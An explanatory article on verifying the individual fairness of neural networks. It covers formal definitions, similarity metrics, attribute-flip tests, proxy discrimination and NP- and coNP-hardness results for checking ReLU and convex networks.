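# Verifying individual fairness of neural networks: formal methods, their limits and sampling-based alternatives

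## What individual fairness asks of a model

Individual fairness requires models that make or inform decisions about people to give similar results to those who are alike for the purposes of the decision. It applies to a bank's credit model, software that ranks job applicants, and a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The idea is far older than these models, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's "justice as consistency".

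Comparing a neural network's outputs for two applicants is easy, but individual fairness must hold for every possible pair of similar applicants. With a dozen features, there are usually far too many pairs to check one by one. Researchers therefore state the property mathematically and try to prove or refute it from the network's weights. This is called verification, and it requires a precise definition of individual fairness.

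### Two ways to write the requirement down

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the field its standard definition. They assume a similarity metric: a function d that gives, for any two people x and y, how far apart the two are for the task at hand. For a loan, d might depend on income and repayment history and not at all on eye colour. Their model M does not hand each person a fixed outcome. It assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval. The model is fair if, for every x and y,

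D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two distributions lie. With a yes-or-no outcome, one natural D is just the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. Mathematicians call an inequality of this kind a Lipschitz condition, and it means that the output cannot change faster than the input. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points.

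The condition relies on randomized outcomes. Under a rule with fixed outcomes, the outcomes of an approved and a rejected applicant are 1 apart, so the inequality fails for any such pair whose distance is below 1, and every cut-off produces pairs like that. The condition also has a useless solution, which is to give everybody the same distribution. For example, a model that rejects every applicant would pass any verifier of individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by adding a loss function and looking for the most useful model among the fair ones.

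John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, wanted a property that they could check on a finished model, and they wrote the requirement with two thresholds. A model f has epsilon-delta individual fairness if, for every pair of valid inputs x and y,

d(x, y) ≤ epsilon implies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ delta.

An input is valid if every feature lies in its permitted range and takes a whole-number value where required, as with number of children. For a model that outputs a label instead of a number, delta is zero, so similar people must get the same label. Two valid, similar inputs that break the rule form an unfair pair, or counterexample.

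The two forms are related but not equivalent. The Lipschitz condition applies at every distance, and the permitted gap in treatment shrinks to zero as two people become identical. The epsilon-delta form has a single cut-off distance. Within it, the treatment of even near-identical people may differ by up to delta, and beyond it there is no direct limit. A Lipschitz model always passes the epsilon-delta test with delta equal to epsilon. The converse is false, because a small, sudden jump in the score between two neighbours can pass the epsilon-delta test and still violate the Lipschitz condition. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses an intermediate version, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side of the Lipschitz inequality.

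The epsilon-delta form is flexible, but someone has to choose both numbers, and a model that is fair at one epsilon may be unfair at a larger one with the same delta. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition into an optimisation problem. For a fixed epsilon, delta-max is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| over all valid pairs with d(x, y) ≤ epsilon. The model is fair for every delta at or above delta-max and unfair for every delta below it. Most methods for verifying the individual fairness of neural networks amount to computing delta-max, bounding it, or searching for pairs with large output differences.

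### What counts as similar

Everything so far depends on d. Benussi and colleagues work with three families of metric.

The weighted l_p metric takes the gap between two people on each feature, raises it to the power p, multiplies it by a weight for that feature, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

d(x, y) = (Σ wᵢ·|xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is a weighted sum of the gaps. As p grows, the largest gap dominates, and in the limit, l_∞, only that gap counts. If the analyst gives sex or race a weight of zero, two people who differ only in that attribute are at distance zero and count as identical.

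The Mahalanobis metric has the form d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S (x − y)), where S is a matrix. A diagonal S gives a weighted l_2 metric. The more general form is useful because the off-diagonal entries of S can account for correlated features. Benussi and colleagues learn S from data. They first train a simple classifier to predict the protected attribute, such as race, from all the other features. The classifier's weights give directions in the feature space along which people of different races tend to differ. They then choose S so that movement along those directions adds nothing to the distance. If postcode were the only feature that predicted race, two applicants with different postcodes and otherwise equal records would be at distance zero.

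An embedding metric maps each person to a new set of numbers, for instance with a small neural network, and measures the distance between these sets. It can express subtler notions of similarity, but people will find it harder to interpret and debate.

John and colleagues use a simpler definition that suits tables of personal data. They sort the features into groups and give each group its own threshold. Two people are similar if they differ on every feature by no more than its group's threshold, for example five years for age and 1,000 euros for income. A threshold of zero requires an exact match, and an unlimited one allows any difference. When all thresholds are positive, this is equivalent to using a weighted l_∞ metric, because two people are similar exactly when the largest difference, after dividing each by its threshold, is at most 1.

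Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. A verifier cannot establish whether a given metric is the right one.

### The attribute-flip test

If the protected attribute has an unlimited threshold and every other feature has a threshold of zero, two inputs are similar exactly when they agree on every feature except possibly the protected one. With delta also at zero, changing only the protected attribute must never change the decision. This requirement is attribute-flip fairness, which John and colleagues point out is a special case of their definition.

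They also give an example of how individual fairness can fail. Their linear model of income, trained on the widely used Adult census data, predicts an income of at least $50,000 a year for a 60-year-old married white man with a bachelor's degree who works eight hours a week in a professional job. Changing only his race from "White" to "Other" drops the prediction below $50,000. Those two inputs are an unfair pair, and one such pair is enough to prove that the model is not individually fair.

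The literature uses inconsistent names for this property. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) calls a violation of it "causal discrimination", while *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) calls the property "causal fairness". *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) and *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) call it "individual fairness", the phrase Dwork and colleagues use for something much broader. A certificate of "individual fairness" may therefore cover only the effect of flipping the protected attribute. The narrow version is attractive because nobody has to defend a similarity metric.

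*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) defines a relaxed query in which the protected attribute differs and the other features may also differ slightly, for instance age by up to five years. A model that passes the relaxed query also passes the plain flip, but the reverse does not always hold. With this age tolerance, a model that outputs hard decisions can pass over the whole input space only if its decisions do not depend on age at all. If changing only the age ever changes the decision, the change happens between two neighbouring ages, which are well within the five-year tolerance. One can show that this leaves an unfair pair somewhere, whatever effect the protected attribute has. A tolerance on ordinary features makes more sense for a score or a probability, where delta can be above zero.

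### A worked example

Take a credit score with two ordinary features x1 and x2 and a protected attribute s, all between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.05·s

Suppose s can vary freely, and two applicants count as similar if they are within 0.1 of each other on x1 and on x2. The gap reaches delta-max when every term changes in the direction that widens it. A difference of 0.1 in x1 contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a difference of 0.1 in x2 in the opposite direction contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and flipping s from 0 to 1 contributes 0.05. Delta-max is therefore 0.13.

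The model is therefore fair for delta = 0.15 and unfair for delta = 0.10. One pair that violates the 0.10 limit is an applicant with x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4 and s = 1, who scores 0.23, and an applicant with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5 and s = 0, who scores 0.10. If the bank deletes s from the formula, delta-max falls to 0.08. It stays above zero because the epsilon-delta form also limits how much the score may change with small differences in the ordinary features.

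Once the bank turns the score into a decision, the effect of flipping s also depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores 0.20 or above. The applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 gets 0.23 with s = 1 and 0.18 with s = 0, so flipping s alone changes the decision. An applicant who scores 0.40 or more with either value of s is approved despite the same 0.05 difference.

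For a linear model, individual fairness therefore depends on the coefficients. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that, among all weighted l_p metrics, exactly one is the tightest under which a given linear regression model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. It has p = 1, and its weights are the absolute values of the model's coefficients. For the credit score, that metric is 0.5·|gap in x1| + 0.3·|gap in x2| + 0.05·|gap in s|. They suggest computing the metric that a model already satisfies and asking whether it is defensible, instead of fixing a metric first and testing the model against it. For the credit score, this would mean justifying the weight of 0.05 on the protected attribute s.

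### Why a network needs a search over all pairs

Neural networks lack this convenience. A typical hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. The unit is off, meaning it outputs 0, when z is negative, and it passes z through unchanged otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore linear on each of many regions of its input space, with different coefficients in each.

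A single extra unit is enough to show the trouble. Change the credit score to

score = 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.4·max(0, x1 + s − 1.5)

When x1 is at most 0.5, the new unit is off for both values of s, so the protected attribute has no effect. At x1 = 1, the unit is on for s = 1 and off for s = 0, so flipping s changes the score by 0.2. An auditor who looked only at applicants with x1 below 0.4, and at everyone similar to them, would report a largest gap of 0.08, but the true delta-max is 0.28. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units, which is the basic reason exact checking is intractable in general.

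The auditor's result in the example was correct, but only as a local property, which concerns the surroundings of given inputs. A global property covers every pair in the input space. Zhang and Sun note that a model with global individual fairness also has local fairness everywhere, but that a local result does not carry over to the whole space.

Most tools for proving properties of neural networks come from work on adversarial robustness, a local property. That work began with the discovery that a tiny change to an input, such as unnoticeable noise in a photograph, can completely change a network's answer. A robustness verifier takes one fixed input and tries to prove that no small change to it alters the label. Yeom and Fredrikson stress that robustness and individual fairness are closely related, since both limit how far the output may move when the input moves slightly. In fairness verification,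 however, neither person is fixed, so the verifier must search over x and y at the same time. Biswas and Rajan explain that it must therefore encode two copies of the same network, one for each person, with twice as many input variables. Benussi and colleagues add that the approximations that make robustness proofs fast are valid only near the fixed input. A fairness proof needs approximations that hold over the whole input space, and those are looser. Robustness also involves no protected attribute, whereas in fairness verification one input may vary across its full range while the others barely change.

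### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can prove a model fair, find an unfair pair, or end undecided, often because it ran out of time. Two properties describe how far to trust a verifier, and John and colleagues define them for this problem.

A verifier is sound if its answer "fair" is always correct. It is complete if it always finishes with either a correct "fair" or a genuine unfair pair. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "undecided" would be sound, so it also matters how often a sound verifier reaches a verdict. Achieving completeness takes much more computing time.

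Sound but incomplete methods usually work by relaxation. They replace the real problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, so the easier problem's optimum is at least as large as delta-max and serves as a certified upper bound. Suppose that a relaxation of the first credit score, whose delta-max is 0.13, yields a certified bound of 0.14. This bound proves that the model is fair for delta = 0.15. The model is also fair for delta = 0.135, but the bound is too loose to prove it, so the verifier returns no verdict. For delta = 0.10 the model is unfair, but proving that requires an actual pair of valid applicants whose scores differ by more than 0.10. The score difference between any valid pair, however the pair was found, is a lower bound on delta-max.

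Failure to certify a model is therefore not evidence that it discriminates, and even a long search that finds no unfair pairs does not prove that none exist.

### Group fairness is a different claim

Much public argument about biased models concerns group fairness, which compares average outcomes between groups. The simplest version, statistical parity, requires different groups to receive favourable outcomes at the same rate. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of those over 40 do, the gap is ten percentage points.

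Equal group averages can hide discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates match, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants. Discrimination can also cancel out in the averages when a model favours one group among some applicants and the other group among the rest. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to meet a quota now and justify excluding the minority later.

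If the metric reflects qualifications, individual fairness rules such schemes out, because it is a worst-case requirement that a single pair can violate. But it does not guarantee equal rates. If a metric for creditworthiness places most members of one group far from most members of another, a model can treat similar people alike and still approve the two groups at very different rates. Dwork and colleagues show that the Lipschitz condition ensures statistical parity between two groups only if the groups as wholes are close under the metric. They measure this closeness with the earthmover distance, the least average distance that members of one group must be moved to match the other. *The Fairness Field Guide* observes that the requirement compares only people who are similar. It leaves almost entirely open how a model should treat two very different people.

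The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. An auditor can estimate an approval rate, with an error bar, from a few thousand cases, but no sample of that size can rule out an unfair pair elsewhere in the input space.

### Why not just delete the attribute?

One objection to the attribute-flip test is that a network passes without any verification if the developer leaves sex out of the inputs, because changing sex then cannot change the output. This policy is usually called fairness through unawareness, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that every model without the attribute among its inputs satisfies it by definition. If a developer can pass the test by deleting a column, elaborate provers seem unnecessary.

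The usual answer is that other features act as proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions names on a résumé and browsing histories, either of which can reveal a person's gender. Urban and colleagues give the example of postcode as a proxy for race. Galhotra and colleagues recount that in 2016 Amazon used software to decide which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. Although race was not an explicit input, the software excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every neighbourhood around them.

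Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 credit applications to a lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression without any sensitive attributes still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, where 1 means that the group got favourable outcomes at the same rate as everyone else. A neural network on the same data was more accurate but had a lower ratio of 0.58.

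These are group measures from a single lender, and they do not show that any model failed a flip test. A model without the attribute among its inputs passes that test. But the proxy argument shows that passing is weak evidence of fairness, which is a criticism of the flip test as much as of the developer who deleted the column. Urban and colleagues partly address the problem by declaring the postcode itself sensitive and flipping that.

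Deleting the attribute can also make a model worse. Urban and colleagues consider a lender that must ignore age below some threshold but may consider it above. No model can follow that rule without knowing the age. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering while the majority's go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for finance graduates will pick the wrong people from the minority.

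In practice, developers often keep the protected attribute as an input. The COMPAS program, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, takes gender as an input, and Galhotra and colleagues report that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began classifying job seekers by their chances of finding work in November 2018, using age, gender and citizenship among other inputs, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *When algorithms divide people* (2019). *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes an illustrative model in the agency's own documentation that subtracts 0.14 from a person's score for being female. Another variable, for care obligations, applied only to women. The agency defended the score as a realistic picture of the labour market. The country's data protection authority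 declared the system illegal in August 2020, according to an update to *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019).

The flip test is far from trivial for models like these. However, the Austrian documentation describes an additive score, so anyone with the coefficients can easily see the effect of sex. It shows that public bodies do use protected attributes as model inputs, but it is weaker evidence on whether they do so in neural networks, where a verifier would be useful.

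The epsilon-delta form deals with the objection better, because its metric can draw on information that the model does not have. If s is deleted from the first credit score, the score passes the flip test automatically. But x1 might be a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood that predicts the protected attribute so well that a learned metric gives differences in x1 no weight. Two applicants from opposite ends of the x1 scale then count as similar if they are within 0.1 on x2, and their scores can differ by up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. Under the metric that held x1 to within 0.1, the same formula had a delta-max of 0.08. Benussi and colleagues also found certified bounds above 0.5 for real networks that they had trained without the sensitive features.

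## Complexity proofs: why exact checking is intractable

Proofs show that no fast method can check fairness exactly for every ReLU network, unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. For linear models, a fast method exists. The proofs are needed because a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, but an algorithm might not need to check them one by one. Fifty names can be arranged in more than 10⁶⁴ orders, yet a computer sorts them instantly because it doesn't try each order.

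### The easy case: linear models

Take the first credit score, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.05·s, and treat all its features as continuous. Computing delta-max means choosing two applicants, (x1, x2, s) and (y1, y2, t), so as to maximise

0.5·(x1 − y1) − 0.3·(x2 − y2) + 0.05·(s − t).

The absolute value in the definition of delta-max is unnecessary because swapping the two applicants only reverses the sign. All six numbers must lie between 0 and 1. The condition that x1 and y1 differ by at most 0.1 is equivalent to two inequalities, x1 − y1 ≤ 0.1 and y1 − x1 ≤ 0.1, and x2 and y2 need two more. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, with an optimum of 0.13.

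Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses this to prove that robustness checks take polynomial time for networks whose units are all linear, under the l_1 and l_∞ metrics. If some features can take only whole values, the linear program becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for MILPs in general.

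Linear programs are the simplest convex problems. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the segment joining any two points on it, like a bowl, and concave if it never falls below that segment, like a dome. A convex problem is one of minimising a convex function, or maximising a concave one, over a convex set. Such problems are usually tractable because a solution that no small change can improve is the best solution overall, so an algorithm can find it by making small improvements until none is left.

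### A convex score can still be hard to check

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with two hidden units and a single input between −1 and 1, computes the absolute value |x|, which is convex. Two inputs x′ and x″ count as similar if they differ by at most ε, for some ε no larger than 1. The pairs (1, 1 − ε) and (−1, −1 + ε) both give a difference f(x′) − f(x″) of ε. No similar pair gives a larger difference, since |x| never changes faster than x. But the midpoint of these two pairs is (0, 0), where the difference is 0.

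In a convex problem, the midpoint of two optimal solutions is also optimal. So the search for delta-max is not a convex problem here, although f is a convex function.

In this example the two peaks are equally high, so it doesn't matter which one a search finds. That changes if the left arm is twice as steep, as in f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). The function is still convex, but delta-max is now 2ε, and only pairs on the left reach it. A search that starts from two positive inputs and takes only small steps that increase the difference stops at ε, because moving the pair to the left side would first reduce the difference.

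The search for delta-max maximises f(x′) − f(x″) over both people at once, so it is a convex problem only if this difference is concave in x′ and x″ together. That requires f to be concave when x″ is fixed, and −f to be concave, which makes f convex, when x′ is fixed. Only linear functions (plus a constant) are both concave and convex. Training a convex network therefore makes the model easy to minimise, but does not make its delta-max easy to find.

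### NP-hard and coNP-complete

Adding up one V-shaped function for each of n inputs produces a function with 2ⁿ equally good corners. Optimizing it is still easy, because a solver can treat each input separately. The problem becomes hard when further units make the best choice for one input depend on the choices for others.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause is a condition like "a or b or not c". Finding such an assignment may take a very long time, but checking a proposed one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would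 yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or any of the thousands of equivalent problems, most researchers believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that none exists.

If the answer to "is this model fair?" is no, an unfair pair is evidence for that answer. Problems whose "no" answers can be certified in this way form the class coNP. A problem is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Such a problem is as intractable as an NP-complete one. When checking fairness is coNP-complete, every unfair model has a short proof of its unfairness, but fair models cannot all have short proofs of fairness unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few researchers believe.

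### Certifying a violation

The first complexity results for ReLU networks concerned reachability, the question of whether some valid input leads to an output in a specified set. Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

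One flaw concerned the certificate, which has to be short. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input, run the network on it and check the output, but inputs are real numbers, and they gave no argument that a suitable input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use a certificate that lists whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Let z be the weighted sum that a unit receives. If the unit is listed as on, its equation becomes "z ≥ 0 and the output equals z"; if it is listed as off, "z ≤ 0 and the output equals 0". Every condition is now linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether some input satisfies them all. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), derives from this that if a suitable input exists, one with a short description exists too.

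Wurm's *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* moves from reachability to a property of pairs of inputs. Global ε-δ robustness, as Wurm defines it, requires that for all inputs x and x̄ within ε of each other, the outputs N(x) and N(x̄) lie within δ of each other. For a model with one output, this is epsilon-delta individual fairness with an equally weighted l_∞ metric and with every vector of real numbers counted as a valid person. Separate thresholds for age and income only rescale the inputs, and permitted ranges only add linear constraints. The proof carries over to individual fairness, although the paper is not about fairness.

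The certificate for a violation is the on/off state of every unit in two copies of the network, one copy for each person. These states impose linear conditions. Together with the requirements that the inputs be within ε of each other and the outputs differ by more than δ, they form a linear program, and any solution is an unfair pair. Because this program can be solved in polynomial time, verifying that a network is fair is in coNP.

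Without the right guess, a naive exact verifier must try the activation patterns one after another. Two copies of a network with only 32 hidden units have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. At a million linear programs a second, checking all 2⁶⁴ would take more than 580,000 years.

### Encoding a formula in a network

Wurm proves that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than trying all patterns. The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network whose delta-max depends on whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

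The network has one input for each variable in the formula. It clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), to get a value v. One unit then computes 2·ReLU(v − ½), which is positive only if v is above ½ and represents "the variable is true". Another computes 2·ReLU(½ − v), which is positive only if v is below ½ and represents "the variable is false". At least one of the two is always 0, and their sum is a V shape with its lowest point at ½, as in the absolute-value example. For each clause, the network adds the values for the clause's three literals and caps the sum at 1. Its output is the total over all m clauses.

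If every input variable is ½, all these values are 0 and so is the output. If an assignment satisfies the formula, setting the true variables to 1 and the false ones to 0 gives every clause its full value, and the output is m. If no assignment satisfies it, every input vector leaves at least one clause at 0, so the output never exceeds m − 1. Let ε be infinite, so that all pairs count as similar, and set δ = m − ½. The network then violates the property exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

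For example, the formula "a, and not a" has no satisfying assignment. Its network has a single input, v, and two clauses. Since v cannot be both above and below ½, one of the clauses always contributes nothing, so Delta-max is 1 and the model passes the test with δ = 1.5.

The result does not depend on an infinite ε, which is unrealistic because it treats everybody as similar. Since the network clips its inputs, one can divide each input by 0.1 before the clipping. The output then changes only as inputs vary between 0 and 0.1. Any two inputs in that range are within 0.1 of each other, so delta-max for ε = 0.1 equals the original network's delta-max for infinite ε.

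The attribute-flip test is no easier in the worst case. The reduction extends to it by adding a protected attribute s and passing the output through one more unit, ReLU(output + m·s − m). With s = 0 the result is always 0, and with s = 1 it is the original output. The largest effect of flipping s is m if the formula has a satisfying assignment and at most m − 1 otherwise.

### Euclidean metrics and sigmoid units

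The certificate relies on everything being linear once the on/off states are fixed. Under a Euclidean metric, or the Mahalanobis metric that Benussi and colleagues learn from data, the similarity condition contains squares, and Wurm points out that the proof of membership in coNP then fails. The problem does not get any easier, because all pairs are similar under every metric when ε is infinite, so the 3-SAT construction still works. But an exact, short certificate is no longer guaranteed. Even for the model x1 + x2, with a Euclidean ε of 1, delta-max is √2, which is irrational. For a single score this probably matters little in practice, because the problem that remains once the states are fixed is still convex, and a solver can get as close to its optimum as needed.

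The sigmoid function, eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), is a smooth curve from 0 to 1 with no linear pieces, so a verifier has no on/off states to guess. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for networks with a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and the similar tanh, exact verification is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The problem is still open, so it is unknown whether a sound and complete verifier for these networks can exist, even with unlimited running time.

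Isac and colleagues report that reachability is NP-complete for sigmoid networks too if the verifier may accept outputs that miss the target by a small fixed margin. Many classifiers use ReLU in the hidden layers and a sigmoid only at the output, to turn a score into a probability. If the model outputs only a label, the verifier can drop that sigmoid, because the probability is above one half exactly when the score is above zero.

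### How the Lipschitz constant relates to delta-max

Most of the later results concern a related quantity, the model's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for every pair of inputs. The condition of Dwork and colleagues is equivalent to L ≤ 1. Since delta-max is at most L·ε, any upper bound on L also gives a certified bound for epsilon-delta fairness.

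For a ReLU network, L is the steepness of the steepest linear region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof of this. Under the l_∞ metric, a region's steepness is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and under l_1 it is the largest absolute value. If ε is small enough that two inputs at distance ε fit inside the steepest region along its steepest direction, delta-max is exactly L·ε.

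For larger ε the two can be far apart. In the second credit score, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.4·max(0, x1 + s − 1.5), the coefficients are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4 wherever the extra unit is on. Two similar applicants may differ by 0.1 on x1, by 0.1 on x2 and by 1 on s. Multiplying the steepest coefficients by these differences gives a bound of 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.4 = 0.52, but the true delta-max is 0.28. The bound is calculated as if the extra unit stayed on all the way from s = 0 to s = 1, but the unit is on for at most half of that distance. If s is a yes-or-no attribute, no valid applicant has a value of s between 0 and 1.

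The searches also differ, because computing L requires looking at one region at a time, while delta-max involves two people who may be in different regions. A proof that L is hard to compute therefore does not automatically apply to delta-max, and each construction must be checked to see whether it does.

According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. Wurm adds a matching result for the l_∞ metric, again using the 3-SAT network.

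### Hardness with few inputs

The 3-SAT network needs one input per variable, so a hard formula requires a network with many inputs. Models that make predictions about people often have only a dozen. One could hope that checking time grows steeply only with the number of inputs, and moderately with the size of the network.

Exact checking takes polynomial time if the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all linear regions of a network, layer by layer, and solves a linear program on each. For d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, it takes roughly nᵈ steps, and each further hidden layer adds d to the exponent. The number of regions therefore grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has up to about 167,000 regions with 3 inputs and up to about 10¹⁵ with 12. The hope was for an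 algorithm in which d does not appear in the exponent of n, for example one that takes 2ᵈ·n³ steps. Problems that allow this are called fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for computing the Lipschitz constant or for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, which is a stronger but common assumption, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method.

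Their construction encodes the problem of deciding whether a graph whose points have k colours contains k mutually connected points, one of each colour. The network has only k inputs, and the value of each input selects a point of one colour. Each point has a whole-number code. For each point, three ReLU units produce a narrow spike that reaches 1 when the input for its colour equals its code. For each connection between two points, three more units produce a ridge that reaches 1 when the sum of the two corresponding inputs equals the sum of the two codes. The codes are chosen so that each of these sums identifies a single connection. With k = 3, the output can reach 6, from three spikes and three ridges, if the graph contains three mutually connected points of different colours. Otherwise it never exceeds 5.

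The same construction shows that checking epsilon-delta fairness also becomes hard as the number of inputs grows, even for networks with one hidden layer. The output is 0 outside the spikes and ridges, so if all pairs count as similar, delta-max is either 6 or at most 5. Rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any finite ε.

### Depth and approximation

Exact checking is trivial for a network with a single input and one hidden layer, because n units cut the input line into at most n + 1 pieces. But it is hard for deep ReLU networks, even with one input, as Li, Liu and You (2026) prove as a side result in their control engineering paper, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*.

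The construction starts with a tent, a function built from two ReLU units that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Feeding the tent's output into another tent gives two peaks, a third tent gives four, and n tents in a row divide the interval into 2ⁿ pieces. Each piece can stand for one way of assigning true and false to n variables. Further layers count how many clauses of a formula each assignment satisfies and output, on its piece, a small tent whose height is that count.

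The steepest slope, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, is then proportional to the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. For clauses with two literals, even approximating that number within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard, and Li and colleagues extend this limit to the Lipschitz constant. The limit also applies to delta-max, because the output falls to 0 between the small tents, so the largest output difference between two inputs is the height of the tallest tent. Those two inputs are extremely close together.

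Froese and colleagues prove a stronger result for the same setting. For deep networks with one input, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, because it is hard even to tell whether the constant is zero. An algorithm accurate to within a factor of 1,000 would still have to distinguish zero from every other value. If the number of inputs can grow, the problem is this hard even with two hidden layers.

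On a connected range of inputs, delta-max and the Lipschitz constant are each zero exactly when the output never changes, so the result also covers delta-max. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time relaxation that always produces a sound certified bound must overestimate delta-max on some networks by more than a factor of 1,000, or any other constant factor. Better engineering can only make such networks rarer.

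Narrow networks are also hard to check exactly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer, when the inputs range over a box. For sigmoid and tanh networks with a tolerance, six units per layer are enough to make the problem hard. The paper concludes that the computation needed for certification grows with depth, not width.

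### Networks that are convex by design

Some developers guarantee that a network is convex by allowing no negative weights after the first layer. Until recently it was unclear whether these input-convex networks were easier to check when the number of inputs is small. Earlier proofs did not settle this because they relied on positive and negative output weights that cancel, as in the narrow spikes above, and a convex network cannot form a spike that falls back to zero on both sides.

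Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, closed most of this gap for the Euclidean metric. They consider about the simplest convex network there is:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x)

Each aᵣ is a vector of weights, one for each input, and there are no constant terms. The absolute-value network is the case with one input and the weights 1 and −1. Where a particular set of units is on, the gradient of f is the sum of their weight vectors. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the vectors a₁ to aₙ.

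Choosing arrows greedily can fail. Take (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The longest single arrow is (3, 0), with length 3, and adding either or both of the others makes the total shorter. The best choice is the other two, which add up to (−4, 0), with length 4. One can try all eight subsets of three arrows, but n arrows have 2ⁿ subsets, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the best total reaches a given length is NP-complete. They also prove that the problem is hard in the number of inputs, in the same sense as for general networks. This remains true even if all weights are whole numbers and no unit uses more than nine inputs.

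For these networks, delta-max equals L·ε for every ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, and f(0) = 0. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the longest total arrow, then the inputs 0 and ε·u are ε apart and their outputs differ by exactly L·ε, the most that a Lipschitz constant of L allows. The hardness result therefore applies to epsilon-delta fairness under the Euclidean metric. It also holds if valid inputs must lie within distance 1 of the origin, as long as ε is at most 1.

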